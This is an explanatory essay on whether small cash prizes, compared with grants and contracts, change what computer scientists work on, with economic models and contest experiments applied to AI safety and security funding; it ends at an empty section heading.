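# Small Cash Prizes and the Direction of Computer Science Research

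## What a research prize is, and what counts as changing someone's work

A research prize is a payment that a sponsor makes for a scientific or technical result. Early in the 18th century, the British Parliament offered one for an instrument that could determine longitude at sea. Napoleon's government later offered 12,000 francs for a better way to preserve soldiers' food. That was more than four years' pay for a French captain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Prize Competitions* (2018), a briefing for US lawmakers. Nicolas François Appert won the prize in 1809 for his method of heating food in airtight jars, which became the basis of modern canning.

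Many computer science prizes are relatively small, from a few thousand dollars to a few hundred thousand. Some funders use them to draw researchers towards AI safety (keeping AI systems from causing harm) and cyber security (protecting computers and networks from attack). It is an open question whether these prizes change what computer scientists work on or mostly pay for work they would have done anyway.

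Funders who offer this money usually believe, on economic grounds, that both fields get too little research. A software maker that finds and fixes a flaw spares its customers losses that it would not have borne itself, so it spends less looking for flaws than everyone affected would want. An AI developer likewise bears only part of the harm its system might do. Policy writers use the same argument to recommend prizes for drugs against tropical diseases and for climate technology, as Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022) found in *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?*, a literature review for the research group Rethink Priorities.

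Critics dispute the premise. Companies have commercial reasons to want AI systems that follow instructions, and they pay well for the research. A job advertisement from the AI developer Anthropic, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026), offered $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Cyber security is already a large industry. Some critics also think that the dangers AI safety researchers study are too speculative, and that the same people would do more good working on harms that AI already causes. A funder can accept much of this and still think that particular topics are underfunded because no company gains by paying for them, but that narrower claim needs separate evidence for each topic.

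### Prizes, bounties, grants and contracts

An inducement prize is money that a sponsor promises in advance to whoever best meets a stated goal. Challenge Works (2026), an organisation that runs such prizes, describes them as a reward for whoever can "first or most effectively solve a problem". This includes both races to a fixed target and contests in which judges pick the best entry on a set date. In the Netflix Prize, a well-known case from computing, Netflix invited outsiders to design an algorithm that would better predict which films its customers would like.

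A recognition prize is an award for work already done, with no task set in advance. The most famous in computing is the Turing Award, which the Association for Computing Machinery gives each year for major contributions to the field. The distinction between the two kinds of prize is not sharp, because a recognition prize awarded every year may influence researchers who hope to win it.

A bounty is a standing offer to pay for each item of a stated kind. Software companies, for example, run "bug bounties" that pay anyone who reports a genuine security flaw. There is no single winner, and the offer stays open for as long as the company wants more reports.

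A funder awards a grant to a researcher who has proposed a project. The researcher gets the money before doing the work, and the funder keeps little control over the result. The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds much of university computer science in the United States this way. *Future Computing Research (Future CoRe)* (2025) is NSF's call for proposals in subjects from algorithms to robotics.

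A research contract pays for specified work, usually in stages that the funder checks. Under the U.S. Code's *Using procurement contracts* and the section that follows it, a federal agency signs a contract when it mainly wants to acquire something for the government's direct use. It makes a grant when it wants to support an activity that serves the public and does not expect to be closely involved in the work.

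One job can suit several of these instruments. The National Academies' *The Role of Inducement Prizes* (2020), a workshop record, describes an exercise in which officials explained how they would clean up a rich dataset and open it to outside users. Sarah Hughes of the National Institute of Standards and Technology said her agency might do the work itself, hire a vendor to convert the data, or offer a prize if it wanted outside ideas.

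Economists call grants "push funding" because the funder pays for research in advance. With prizes and bounties, or "pull funding", the funder pays for results afterwards, so researchers bear the cost of work that fails.

### What counts as a small purse

The purse is the total cash that a prize offers. A purse in the tens of thousands of dollars is ordinary for a US government prize. In 2010 Congress authorized every federal agency to run prize competitions, and according to the Congressional Research Service, the median purse under that law was $34,500 in fiscal year 2011 and $41,590 in 2016. Federal agencies offered more than $280 million in prizes between 2010 and 2018, while NSF expects to spend up to $280 million every year on Future Computing Research alone.

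To judge whether $40,000 is a lot, we can compare it with the cost of a doctoral student, the cheapest unit of research labour. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's *FAQ* on graduate support lists a stipend of $51,226 for a doctoral research assistant in 2025–26, not counting tuition and health insurance. At the University of Arizona, a public university, *Graduate Student costs* gives a total of $52,470 for the 2026 fiscal year, though for a medical college. In MIT's computer science department (EECS), the stipend, tuition and insurance for 2024–25 add up to about $120,000, according to *Funding Your Graduate PhD Degree* (2024). Few grants pay that much per student, because MIT subsidises research assistants' tuition (*Research Assistant Tuition Subsidy FAQ*, 2026).

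A professor's project costs more. NSF describes its typical computing project as $150,000 to $250,000 a year for three or four years, up to a total of $1 million. Industry research is even more expensive. Besides the post at $350,000 to $500,000, Anthropic listed one in alignment research (work on making AI systems act as their designers intend) at a base salary of $315,000 to $340,000 plus equity. The table below shows how much time three prizes would buy at these rates, using the higher of the two Anthropic salary ranges and leaving out equity.

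| Purse | PhD student ($52,470 to $120,000 a year) | Professor's project ($150,000 to $250,000 a year) | Industry AI researcher ($350,000 to $500,000 a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 2 to 5 weeks | 7 to 12 days | 4 to 5 days |
| $50,000 | 5 to 11 months | 2 to 4 months | 5 to 7 weeks |
| $500,000 | 4 to 9½ years | 2 to 3 years | 12 to 17 months |

Equity changes the last column a great deal. OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025 (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). That average covers all of its roughly 4,000 staff, so it is only a rough guide to what researchers earn. With that much stock added to the salary, $500,000 would cover about three months of pay.

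The table counts the prize money as a research budget, but an individual winner may take it as income. For a student on the MIT stipend, $5,000 is a tenth of a year's pay, and $50,000 would nearly double their income for the year. For someone earning $350,000, $5,000 is less than 1.5% of salary. A contestant has only a chance of winning these amounts.

A prize costs its funder more than the prize money. Jim English, interviewed for a 2009 McKinsey study that Kudymowa and colleagues quote, warned that a $50,000 award can cost $500,000 or more to run, including publicity and administration.

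### What a prize may change

Suppose a foundation offers $50,000 for the best way to detect a backdoor in an AI model (a planted trigger that makes the model misbehave), and forty teams enter. Their entries may look similar even if the teams came to work on the problem in different ways.

One entry might come from a newcomer, such as a programmer who had never done research and took up the subject because of the contest. Another might come from a professor of databases who works on the problem for a summer and then returns to databases. This is a short-term case of redirection, a researcher's move from one topic to another. The same professor might instead become absorbed in the problem, assign a doctoral student to it and still be publishing on backdoors five years later. Nobody can tell the two kinds of redirection apart when the contest closes, but the lasting kind is worth far more to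 a funder who wants to build up a field.

Other teams were already working in the field. A group halfway through a study of backdoors might hurry to finish by the deadline, or might rewrite the introduction of a paper on a related subject to fit the rules. Some entrants may have had a finished method before the foundation announced the prize. If they submit it and win, the foundation has rewarded work they had already done without the incentive.

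These cases differ in whether they involve additional work, meaning work that researchers would not have done without the prize, grant or contract. The newcomer and the redirected professor both do additional work. The hurried group would have done its work anyway but gets its result sooner, which can matter a good deal if attackers are already planting backdoors. Relabelled and finished work adds nothing to the field, though the prize may bring it to wider notice.

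A researcher redirected by a prize also leaves other work undone. If the professor had been working on encryption, the foundation gets more AI safety research, but there is less cybersecurity research. If a team drops one AI safety project to enter a contest on another, AI safety as a whole may gain nothing.

Sponsors know about these distinctions. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, uses a checklist to decide whether to hold a prize. Its representative told the National Academies workshop that one item is whether the prize will speed up progress "rather than just reward past success". In the U.S. Code's *Prize competitions*, Congress allows agencies to run "participation" competitions, which focus on the contestants more than the product by encouraging them to change their behaviour or learn skills that may be useful after the contest ends.

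### Why counting entries is not enough

Sponsors often report how many people entered, but a contest could receive the same number of entries whether all the teams were new to the subject or none were. In the backdoor contest, the foundation paid $50,000 and received forty entries, or $1,250 per entry. If thirty of the teams had the work well under way before the announcement, the contest produced only ten additional entries, at $5,000 each. If two of those ten teams are still working on the subject three years later, the foundation paid $25,000 for each lasting move into it.

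The count can also be too low, because it leaves out people who started work because of the prize but never submitted anything. Looking only at the winners is probably worse. A team with a year's head start is more likely to produce the best entry, so the money is likely to go disproportionately to people who would have done the work anyway.

Estimates of contestants' spending have a similar weakness. The Ansari X Prize, a $10 million award for a privately financed spacecraft, is often credited with drawing at least $100 million of private money. Kudymowa and colleagues guess that contestants for the average inducement prize of $100,000 or more spend two to ten times its purse, but they had not vetted the underlying figures and suspected that researchers study successful prizes more often than failures. Even an accurate total would include money that contestants would have spent on the same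 work without a prize.

A funder needs to know what the same people would have done without the prize. Nobody can observe that, so the funder has to estimate it from other people. The most convincing way is to choose the prize topics at random. A foundation with ten equally suitable topics could offer prizes for a random five, then track who publishes on each of the ten for several years. It would still have to check that the prize topics had not drawn researchers away from the other five.

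Where a sponsor has already run its prize without drawing lots, researchers can compare the contestants with similar people who did not take part. The usual method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose that contestants went from one paper a year on the topic to three, while similar non-contestants went from one to two. The estimated effect of the prize is then

(3 − 1) − (2 − 1) = 1 paper a year.

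Subtracting the change among non-contestants from the change among contestants removes growth that the whole field shared. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the prize. This is a strong assumption because people choose to enter contests, and those who do may already have been moving towards the subject.

Kudymowa and colleagues describe two studies of this kind. Sigurdson (2021) compared scientists who took part in the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a US military contest for driverless vehicles, with matched scientists who did not. The study covered more than 1,600 people. Over the following ten years, participants had 31% more distinct co-authors a year than the comparison group. This is good evidence that a contest can change how people work, though it does not show that participants changed research topics.

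Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) studied topics more directly. Drawing on 405 prizes and about 11,000 scientific topics, they matched topics whose researchers had won recognition prizes with similar topics that had no prizewinner. In the five to ten years after a prize, the prizewinners' topics had 40% more publications and 37% more entrants than the matched topics. Counting entrants at least separates newcomers from researchers already working on a topic. But juries may favour topics that are about to grow for other reasons, and matching on past records cannot fully rule this out. Neither result isolates the effect of a small cash prize.

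Comparisons of any sort are rare. Kudymowa and colleagues found only one study that established a causal effect of inducement prizes on inventive output, which covered English farm machinery between 1839 and 1939. Challenge Works nevertheless calls challenge prizes "a proven tool to spur innovation". Under the U.S. Code, the White House science office must report to Congress on each competition held under the 2010 law, including why a prize was preferable to a grant or contract and how it advanced the agency's mission. The office does not have to estimate what contestants would have done without the prize.

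To tell all five effects apart, a sponsor would need better records as well as a comparison group. Each entrant's earlier publications would separate newcomers and redirected researchers from people already in the field. Dated drafts or code would show whether the work began before the announcement, and a check some years later would show who stayed in the field. Asking entrants is easier, but people who have just won money, or hope to win it next year, have some reason to say that the prize changed their work.

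## How prizes, grants and contracts differ in economic theory

A funder usually knows less about a research project than the researchers who would carry it out. *The Economics of Invention Incentives* (Wright, 1983) made the first formal comparison of ways to pay for research that took this gap into account. It compared prizes and research contracts with patents, which give an inventor the sole right to sell an invention for a limited time. It left out grants, and later economists had to explain why a funder would pay before seeing results, as grants do.

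### Who knows the cost and who knows the value

A patent owner can charge more than it costs to supply the invention, so some people who would have used it go without. With a prize, the funder pays a lump sum and can then release the invention for everyone to use. If funders and researchers all knew each project's cost and value, there would be no reason to accept the higher prices that patents allow. The funder could choose the best projects and pay for them on delivery, as Gallini and Scotchmer (2002) explain in *Intellectual Property*, a review that follows Wright's approach.

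The choice between patents, prizes and contracts depends on what the funder does not know. If only companies can tell which inventions are worth making, patents work well, because a company that backs a worthless invention loses its own money. If the funder knows what a solution would be worth but not what it would cost, a prize has most of the same advantages without the high prices that patents lead to. The funder names the goal, and researchers who think they can reach it cheaply enough come forward. A contract is more flexible because the funder can negotiate with several researchers, find out which is most efficient and make an offer only to that one. But negotiation is slow and costly, and the funder must already have a worthwhile project in mind.

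Patents do little to reward the discovery of basic knowledge. Maurer and Scotchmer (2003) point out in *Procuring Knowledge* that even if someone could patent the fact that DNA is a double helix, they would struggle to collect a royalty every time somebody used it. The same is true of most findings about how AI models behave.

Wright's model also covers how many researchers a reward attracts. In it, all researchers have the same idea for solving the problem, any attempt may fail, and only the funder is uninformed. Maurer and Scotchmer use a version in which each team tries a different approach. If each approach fails independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n approaches succeeds is 1 − pⁿ.

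Suppose a new security tool would be worth $200,000 to a foundation, and each attempt to build it costs $5,000 and has an even chance of success. The first attempt is worth $100,000 on average, the second adds $50,000, and the fifth adds $6,250. A sixth would add only $3,125, which is less than it costs, so the best number of attempts is five.

Teams deciding whether to enter a contest compare their own costs with their expected winnings rather than making this calculation. With a prize of $50,000, nine teams would enter, because each could expect to win about $5,500. With a prize of $15,000, only two would. A prize of $28,000 would attract exactly five, but the foundation can only work that out if it knows the cost and the odds, and in that case it could just as well sign contracts with five teams. A prize works better than contracts when the teams know something the foundation does not.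 If they can see that the tool is impossible to build, nobody enters and the foundation keeps its money, whereas five contractors might have taken the work anyway.

### Tournaments, where the best entry wins

Some prizes reward results that anyone can check. In the RSA Factoring Challenge, a security company offered $10,000 or more to anyone who could find the prime factors of a given large number. A proposed answer can be checked with one multiplication, even though finding the factors is extremely hard.

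Most research is harder to judge. Experts may agree that one paper is better than another without being able to prove it to a court. Economists call such quality observable but not verifiable. A funder could therefore claim, once the work is done, that no entry was good enough and keep the money, and researchers who expect this will not enter.

In a research tournament, the funder solves this problem by promising to pay the whole purse to the best entry, whatever its quality, so the funder saves no money by picking a worse one. Google ran a contest like this in 2002, which asked for a program that did "something interesting" with a collection of web pages. The winner combined the pages with census address data so that people could limit a search to one area.

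A tournament gives the funder little control over who takes part. Maurer and Scotchmer imagine a prize of $100 and two firms that could do the work for $60 and $70. If both entered, each would win $50 on average, which is less than its costs, so only one will enter, and it may be the one with the higher costs.

In Curtis Taylor's model in *Digging for Golden Carrots* (1995), each firm pays for repeated attempts over a fixed period and submits its best result at the end. Every extra rival lowers the other firms' chances of winning and gives them less reason to keep trying. Taylor concluded that the sponsor should limit the number of contestants and can charge them a fee to enter. *Prizes or Patents for Technology Procurement* (Brennan, Macauley and Whitefoot, 2011) mentions a related proposal by Fullerton and McAfee (1999), in which the sponsor auctions places in the contest so that only the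 most efficient firms take part.

This advice suits a sponsor who only wants the best result. A foundation trying to bring new people into AI safety may prefer a crowded contest, even if each team does less work, because a fee or an auction would put off newcomers.

Yeon-Koo Che and Ian Gale (2003) went further and let the contestants name their own prizes. Each firm states its price before starting work, and at the end the sponsor buys whichever result is the best value at its stated price. Maurer and Scotchmer give a simplified version with two equally good firms. Suppose each could build a tool worth $500,000 at a cost of $100,000. If both asked for $200,000, each would win half the time and break even on average. But either could then ask for slightly less and win every time, so these prices would not last. In the only stable outcome, both firms choose their prices at random and sometimes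 stay out.

With these numbers, each firm stays out 20% of the time (its cost divided by the value of the tool). The sponsor gets at least one tool 96% of the time, and both firms build it 64% of the time. Since the firms only break even, the sponsor pays $160,000 on average for a tool that one firm could have built for $100,000. The extra money pays for competition, which stops a single supplier from charging up to $500,000. The US Air Force did something similar in the 1970s. After large cost overruns with single suppliers, it began paying two companies to build rival prototypes and compete in flight tests, which led to the F-16 fighter.

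### Why funders pay in advance

A funder cannot recover a grant or force the researcher to do the promised work. Maurer and Scotchmer argue that grants work anyway because a researcher who fails to deliver will not get another grant.

Let c be the cost of a project, ρ the size of the grant, λ the number of fundable ideas the researcher has each year, and r the annual rate at which they discount future income. A researcher who takes the money and does nothing saves c, but loses the surplus on all future grants, which is worth λ(ρ − c)/r today. Doing the work pays if

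c ≤ λ(ρ − c)/r, which is the same as ρ ≥ c(1 + r/λ).

For a $50,000 project and a discount rate of 5%, a researcher with one good idea a year will do the work for a grant of $52,500. A researcher with one idea every ten years would need $75,000, because they have fewer future grants to lose. The funder can therefore set the size of the grant so that applying honestly is not worthwhile for people who rarely have ideas, without having to know who is more creative.

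This reasoning is less reassuring for a funder who wants to draw researchers into a new field. The model relies on the threat of losing future funding, but the database professor who spends a single summer on AI safety has little to lose if an AI safety foundation never funds them again. The professor may still do the work out of interest or to protect their reputation.

Grants can also pay for work that researchers would have done anyway. Gallini and Scotchmer observe that some applicants have already done much of the research when they apply. They compare such a grant to a prize, except that the researcher must convince the funder beforehand that the result might deserve one.

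### When a reward changes the direction of research

Brennan and colleagues built the idea of additional work into their model. A researcher chooses between project X, which the funder wants, and project Y. To make X attractive, the prize must cover the cost of X, the gain that the researcher would have made from Y, and some compensation for the risk that X costs more than expected. The most that the funder should be willing to pay is

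(1 − T) × (value of X − value of Y) − cost of taking on risk,

where both values are the funder's own and T is the probability that the researcher would have chosen X without a prize.

Suppose X costs $20,000 and the researcher could have made $30,000 from Y. Leaving risk aside, the prize must exceed $50,000 to make X the better choice. Suppose also that the funder values X at $100,000 more than Y. If there is a 20% chance that the researcher would have done X anyway, the funder can justify paying up to $80,000, and a prize of $60,000 suits both sides. If that chance is 60%, the funder can justify only $40,000, and no prize is both large enough to work and worth offering. If the researcher would certainly have chosen X anyway, the prize is a waste of money. The model has one researcher who is sure to be paid on finishing. In a real contest the prize would have to be larger, since most entrants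 lose.

Even a prize that changes what researchers work on may draw them to the wrong projects. Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus, in *The Direction of Innovation* (2017), give two reasons why competing firms choose the wrong projects. Firms race towards easy projects because a rival may finish first. They also neglect work whose main benefit is to make other people's discoveries possible, since they do not earn its full value. Bryan and Lemus found that ordinary patents and prizes do not correct both problems, and can even leave society worse off than having no policy. To steer research well, a funder would need to take account of the inventions that nobody ends up making, and it is unlikely to know much about them. For example, a contest to detect one sort of backdoor might attract people who would otherwise have studied how models come to hide behaviour. That study would take longer to produce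 results but might help with many more problems.

### Six points of comparison

The table below compares the three instruments in their simplest forms.

| | Inducement prize | Grant | Research contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the risk of failure? | The entrants | The funder | Both, depending on the terms |
| Who finances the work? | The entrants | The funder, in advance | Usually the funder, in stages |
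| Must success be checkable? | Yes for a fixed target; a tournament needs only trusted judges | No, but the funder needs to know who failed to deliver before | Yes, at each stage |
| Must the funder know who is best? | No | It has to pick promising applicants | It has to pick a contractor |
| Is there duplicated effort? | Often, unless the funder limits entry | Less, if the funder spreads its grants across approaches | Only if the funder hires several teams for the same job |
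| Do rivals keep secrets? | They have good reason to until the deadline | Less, since publishing helps to win the next grant | It depends on the terms |

A prize has to be large enough to cover the cost of failed attempts, because researchers decide whether to enter before they know the outcome. If one attempt in five succeeds and only successes earn anything, the reward must be at least five times the average cost of an attempt. Entrants can also come close to meeting the terms and get nothing. In the 1990s Whirlpool won a $30 million contest to develop an efficient refrigerator, but it had to sell 250,000 of them by 1997 to collect the money. It sold 200,000, and the sponsors did not pay.

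At the National Academies workshop in May 2019, Taylor Gilliland of the National Institutes of Health said his agency used prizes partly because it paid only for results and bore little risk. Philip Brookins, an economist at the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods, worried that losing contestants, who had already spent time and money, might not come back for the next contest.

The speakers disagreed about how well prizes work. Jason Crusan, drawing on his experience at NASA, said that fixed-price contracts worked best when the agency could list deliverables and dates, while prizes worked best when it could describe a problem and private customers might also want the solution. Zorina Khan, an economist at Bowdoin College, was more sceptical. She said that panels of judges choose winners with little transparency and no process for correcting their mistakes, while a company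 that misjudges a market soon finds out. She thought prizes were most useful for work that markets do not drive. Some AI safety research fits that description, but it is also the research for which funders must rely most on judges.

Hoyt Battey said the Department of Energy got better results from its prizes than it would have from traditional grants. He did not say how the department knew this. The department presumably used prizes for problems suited to them, so its experience does not show that prizes would do better elsewhere.

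An open contest is most useful when the funder does not know whom to hire. Challenge Works argues that a prize attracts people with unusual approaches because it sets a goal without dictating the method. If nobody knows which method will work, it makes sense to try several, as in the security tool example, so duplication is not always wasteful. But contestants choose their methods independently, so ten teams may all try the same one. A funder that awards grants can spread them across different methods and shift its money as results come in.

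Switching to a better approach depends on researchers sharing their results. In the 1960s, a Soviet design for nuclear fusion reactors did much better in trials than its competitors, and publicly funded laboratories in other countries switched to it. Maurer and Scotchmer suggest that private rivals might have hidden the evidence to protect their lead.

Contest rules can encourage contestants to share what they learn, though. Netflix gave contestants a discussion board, where some of them shared their progress. Niki Kittur of Carnegie Mellon University told the workshop about a competition that invited its losers to advise the finalists. About 85% were interested, and more than 40% joined a competitor's team as advisers. Appert had to publish his method to collect Napoleon's food prize. A rule like that makes the winning method public, but not the failed attempts, which might have saved other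 researchers time.

### A security tool and an alignment question

Suppose a foundation has $150,000 to spend on two problems. It wants a program that finds dangerous errors in widely used software, and it wants to know whether the reasons an AI model gives for an answer are the real causes of that answer.

The foundation can test the program. It plants 200 errors in a secret collection of software and promises the money to the first team whose program finds 180 of them with no more than ten false alarms. Nobody needs to know in advance whether the winner will be a university group, a company or a student. If every team fails, the foundation keeps the $150,000. The test has to be well designed, because otherwise a team could win with a program that finds planted errors but is bad at finding real ones.

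A contract for the same program makes more sense if one company is clearly ahead. The foundation could pay a third for a prototype, a third when the program passes the test, and a third for two years of maintenance, which a prize winner would have no duty to provide. A grant would be a weaker choice because a professor might use it to develop an interesting new method and publish a paper without producing a program that anyone can run.

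The alignment question has no such test. If the foundation offers $150,000 for an answer, it will have trouble defining what counts as one. It could hold a tournament for the best paper instead, and a good panel could probably pick the strongest entry. But entrants would favour work they could finish by the deadline and that would impress the judges. A careful experiment that found nothing would probably lose, even if it saved other researchers a year.

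A contract would require the foundation to specify the work in advance. It could pay a team to run five experiments on ten models, and it would probably get them. If the second experiment showed that the remaining three were pointless, the team would have to renegotiate or run them anyway. A grant lets the researchers change direction based on what they find, but the foundation takes the risk that they find nothing or return to their old interests.

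This matches the scheme of Brennan and colleagues, who recommend grants when the funder cannot specify its objective, prizes when it knows the objective but not the method, and procurement contracts when it knows both. Kudymowa and colleagues likewise conclude that prizes work best when the goal is clear but the method is unknown.

A grant can also make a problem suitable for a prize. If the grant leads to a reliable test of whether a model's explanations are genuine, the foundation can offer a prize for the method that scores best on that test.

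### The case for paying afterwards in AI safety

In his 2026 essay *AI safety prizes*, Delaney argues that philanthropists should consider paying for AI safety work after researchers have done it. His general case is close to the economists'. Funders often cannot tell who will make a breakthrough, applicants know things about themselves that they cannot easily prove, and in some fields checking a solution is much easier than finding one. Publicity can also attract more effort than the cash alone would.

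Three of his arguments are specific to AI. A funder whose investments are growing quickly could wait and pay a much larger prize later, and he thinks the money could easily more than double. By then, advanced AI systems might be able to help judge entries, so experts would not have to spend time assessing grant applications now. Some researchers also worry that taking money from employees of AI companies would hurt their reputations, which would be less of a problem if those employees endowed a prize with clear criteria and independent judges.

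Delaney is most hopeful about prizes for technology that verifies how data centres use their computer chips, where a funder can specify in detail what it wants. He sees similar opportunities in hardware security and cyber security. He doubts that anyone could write a precise enough specification for solving alignment, or even a narrow part of it. AI control, which is meant to keep a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned, falls in between. A funder could offer a prize for a weak model that reliably catches a stronger one misbehaving, within a fixed computing budget. He thinks AI policy is probably a poor fit for prizes.

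He also lists several ways prizes can go wrong. Contestants may follow the rules without achieving their purpose. They may leave more important work, keep early results to themselves, or repeat what other teams have already done. Some good researchers cannot afford to work for months on the chance of being paid. He adds in a footnote that the prize may not have caused the winning work.

Delaney appears to disagree with Gallini and Scotchmer about what to do when the best researcher is obvious. Delaney, who is concerned with finding the right person, would fund that researcher in advance. Gallini and Scotchmer, who are concerned with effort, say a simple prize works well when only one firm is qualified, because a prize equal to the full value of the result gives the firm the right incentive to work hard. For a university researcher who is already keen on the problem and has no savings, Delaney's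 advice seems better.

In a comment below the essay, a reader challenges the argument from investment returns. The reader argues that the funder gains by waiting only if it expects a higher return than the researchers do. If everyone can double their money in a year, a researcher will value £2 million next year no more than £1 million today, so the funder would have to pay twice as much for the same work.

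The objection is correct but incomplete, because many researchers do not have the same investment opportunities as a wealthy funder. A student with ordinary savings might well accept a delay for much less than a doubling of the prize. A student with no savings may have to borrow at a high rate or take another job, and could demand more for waiting than the funder earns from the delay. Any saving to the funder therefore comes mostly from entrants who can afford to wait, and it is small for a short contest. If a fund doubles every year, holding $50,000 for three months earns about $9,500, some of which the entrants would want as compensation. The prospect of cheaper judging does not depend on anyone's discount rate, but entrants would have to trust a judging process that does not exist yet.

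### Paying some of the money up front

Funders can combine prizes and contracts. Gallini and Scotchmer describe a design by Gandal and Scotchmer (1993) for when the funder knows that a project is worthwhile but not which firm is best. The funder offers a menu of contracts, each with a fixed fee and a prize on delivery. A firm that is confident of success tends to choose a smaller fee and a larger prize, so the funder learns something about the firm's ability from its choice. The prize then gives the firm a reason to work quickly.

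Che, Iossa and Rey (2017), in *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation*, study projects in which the person who has an idea may not be the one who carries it out. They find that the best arrangement combines a cash prize with a contract for the follow-on work. If the idea is valuable enough, the funder should favour its inventor when awarding the contract. Otherwise, the funder should make it harder for the inventor to win. In the security example, whoever wrote an outstanding program could receive the prize and an advantage in bidding to maintain it.

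Another approach is to keep the first stage cheap. NASA's Institute for Advanced Concepts gave grants of up to $75,000 to explore ideas, then up to $500,000 to develop those that looked promising. In the MacArthur Foundation's $100 million competition, applicants only had to propose a project, and the foundation gave the eight semi-finalists technical support. Brookins suggested subsidising or reimbursing a wider group of contestants so that enough of them would enter future contests. Delaney proposes smaller prizes for partial results, and even for promising failures, if the winners share what they found. DARPA has combined advance funding with prizes in its cyber security competitions.

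Advance payments bring back some of the problems that a prize avoids. If the foundation pays $10,000 each to five teams and keeps $50,000 for the winner, it spends $100,000 if someone succeeds and $50,000 if everyone fails. It also has to choose the five teams, which is difficult if it held a contest because it did not know who was good. It can reduce that problem by letting other teams compete for the $50,000 at their own expense, so that a good team it overlooked can still win.

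## When a cash prize is too small to matter

Contestants usually have to do the work before they know whether anyone will pay for it. A researcher has reason to enter a contest if

pV + R + I + (1 − p)L > C + S.

On the left, p is the chance of winning and V is the prize money. R is the benefit to the researcher's reputation from taking part, I is how much they enjoy the problem, and L is what the work would be worth if it didn't win, perhaps as a published paper. On the right, C is the cost of the work, including what the researcher could have earned in that time. S is the cost of switching to the topic, which is zero for someone already working on it.

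If two people each think they have a one-in-twenty chance of winning a $50,000 contest to detect backdoors, their expected winnings are $2,500 each. One is a doctoral student who already studies backdoors and needs a month to prepare an entry. At MIT's stipend, that month costs about $4,300, which is $1,800 more than the expected winnings, but a publishable paper could easily make up the difference. The other is a professor of databases who would need three months, including two to learn the subject. At $15,000 a month, the professor's time would cost $45,000, and the expected winnings would cover less than 6% of that. These costs are invented, but the economist Kyle Myers has estimated that the actual costs of switching research topics are high, at least for biomedical scientists.

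The chance is worth even less than $2,500 to most people, because they prefer a certain sum to a gamble with the same average payout. Wildeford (2022) raised this near the top of his list of objections in *Notes on how prizes may fail*, writing that prizes are often too small to give entrants a good expected return and that people should not ignore risk in their personal finances. One reader replied that this was part of the reason they had considered several contests but never entered one.

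Economists often model risk aversion by assuming that the same percentage change in a person's money matters equally to them however much they have. On that assumption, a student living only on the MIT stipend would give up at most about $1,760 for a one-in-twenty chance of $50,000, and someone with $10,000 would give up at most about $890. If the sponsor instead awarded ten prizes of $5,000 among the same twenty entrants, a chance at one would be worth about $2,190 to the person with $10,000. Wildeford recommends spreading money this way, through honourable mentions and milestone payments, and also suggests giving promising teams start-up money.

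### What contestants spend if they only want the money

The lottery contest is a standard economic model of how much work a prize can draw from people who care only about winning it. Each entrant's chance of winning equals their share of all entrants' spending, as if each dollar's worth of work bought one lottery ticket.

If one entrant spends x and the others spend Y between them, that entrant's expected profit is

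xV/(x + Y) − x.

Another dollar of work raises the expected winnings by YV/(x + Y)², and it is worth spending until that gain falls to one dollar. With N identical entrants, Y equals (N − 1)x. Substituting this in and solving for x gives

x = (N − 1)V/N²,

which is the formula that Morgan, Orzen and Sefton (2010), in *Endogenous entry in contests*, use for entrants who are indifferent to risk. The table below applies it to a purse of $50,000.

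| Entrants | Each spends | All spend together | Average profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $12,500 | $25,000 | $12,500 |
| 5 | $8,000 | $40,000 | $2,000 |
| 20 | $2,375 | $47,500 | $125 |
| 100 | $495 | $49,500 | $5 |

With twenty entrants, each spends $2,375. At the rates used earlier for research labour, that pays for 7 to 17 days of a doctoral student's time, 4 to 6 days of a professor's project, or about 2 days of an industry researcher's salary. Few people could take up a new research topic in that time.

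Under the lottery rule, the entrants' total spending never reaches the purse. Under other rules, it still cannot exceed the purse on average if the entrants want only money. Their expected winnings add up to the purse, and anyone who expects a loss can stay out. In some versions of the model, contestants vary their effort unpredictably, and *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests*, by Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, showed that total spending can then exceed the purse in a particular contest. When a sponsor reports that contestants spent several times the purse, the contestants probably had other reasons to work or misjudged their chances.

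The figure of $2,375 also depends on twenty people entering. Since each makes an average profit of only $125, anyone who would have to spend more than that to learn the subject should stay out. Morgan and colleagues show that if people can choose between the contest and an alternative worth F, the number who enter is √(V/F), rounded down. A switching cost has the same effect as a better alternative. If it is $1,500, five people enter the $50,000 contest, and if it is $10,000, only two do. To double the number of entrants, the sponsor has to roughly quadruple the prize.

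### Why people often spend more

In laboratory contests, people usually spend more than the formula implies. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed these studies and found a median excess of 72%. In the twenty-person contest, that would mean $4,085 each and $81,700 altogether, well above the purse. *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2024) revisited analyses of 30 such contests, which show that the excess also tends to grow with the number of contestants.

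Sheremeta considers several explanations, including mistakes, misjudged odds and the pleasure of winning. Morgan and colleagues cite one of his experiments, in which people made an effort to win a prize worth nothing. The right explanation matters to a sponsor because people who enjoy winning may keep entering, while people who misjudged their chances may learn not to.

Morgan and colleagues had 102 students at the University of Nottingham play fifty rounds, which gave them time to learn. In each round, the members of a six-person group chose between a safe 10 points and a contest for a prize, which was 50 points in some sessions and 200 in others. Contestants bought lottery tickets for one point each. In the first ten rounds, when two people competed for the 50-point prize, they spent 172% more than the formula implies. In the last ten, they spent only 41% more.

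The small prize also attracted too many people. In the second half of the experiment, an average of 2.5 people entered, though only two should have. Over the whole experiment, contestants for the small prize earned about 5% less than people who took the safe points. The large prize attracted slightly too few people, and those who entered earned about 10% more than people who took the safe points. People may have competed for the small prize partly for fun, while fear of losing may have kept some away from the large one.

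This is fairly good news for sponsors with little money, but the stakes were low. The students earned £11.11 on average for about 75 minutes, and they were spending points rather than months of research. In another laboratory experiment, Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2019) found that people entered less often when the alternative paid more. If researchers behave similarly, a small prize will appeal mostly to people whose alternatives pay little, such as students.

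### Can a small payment do harm?

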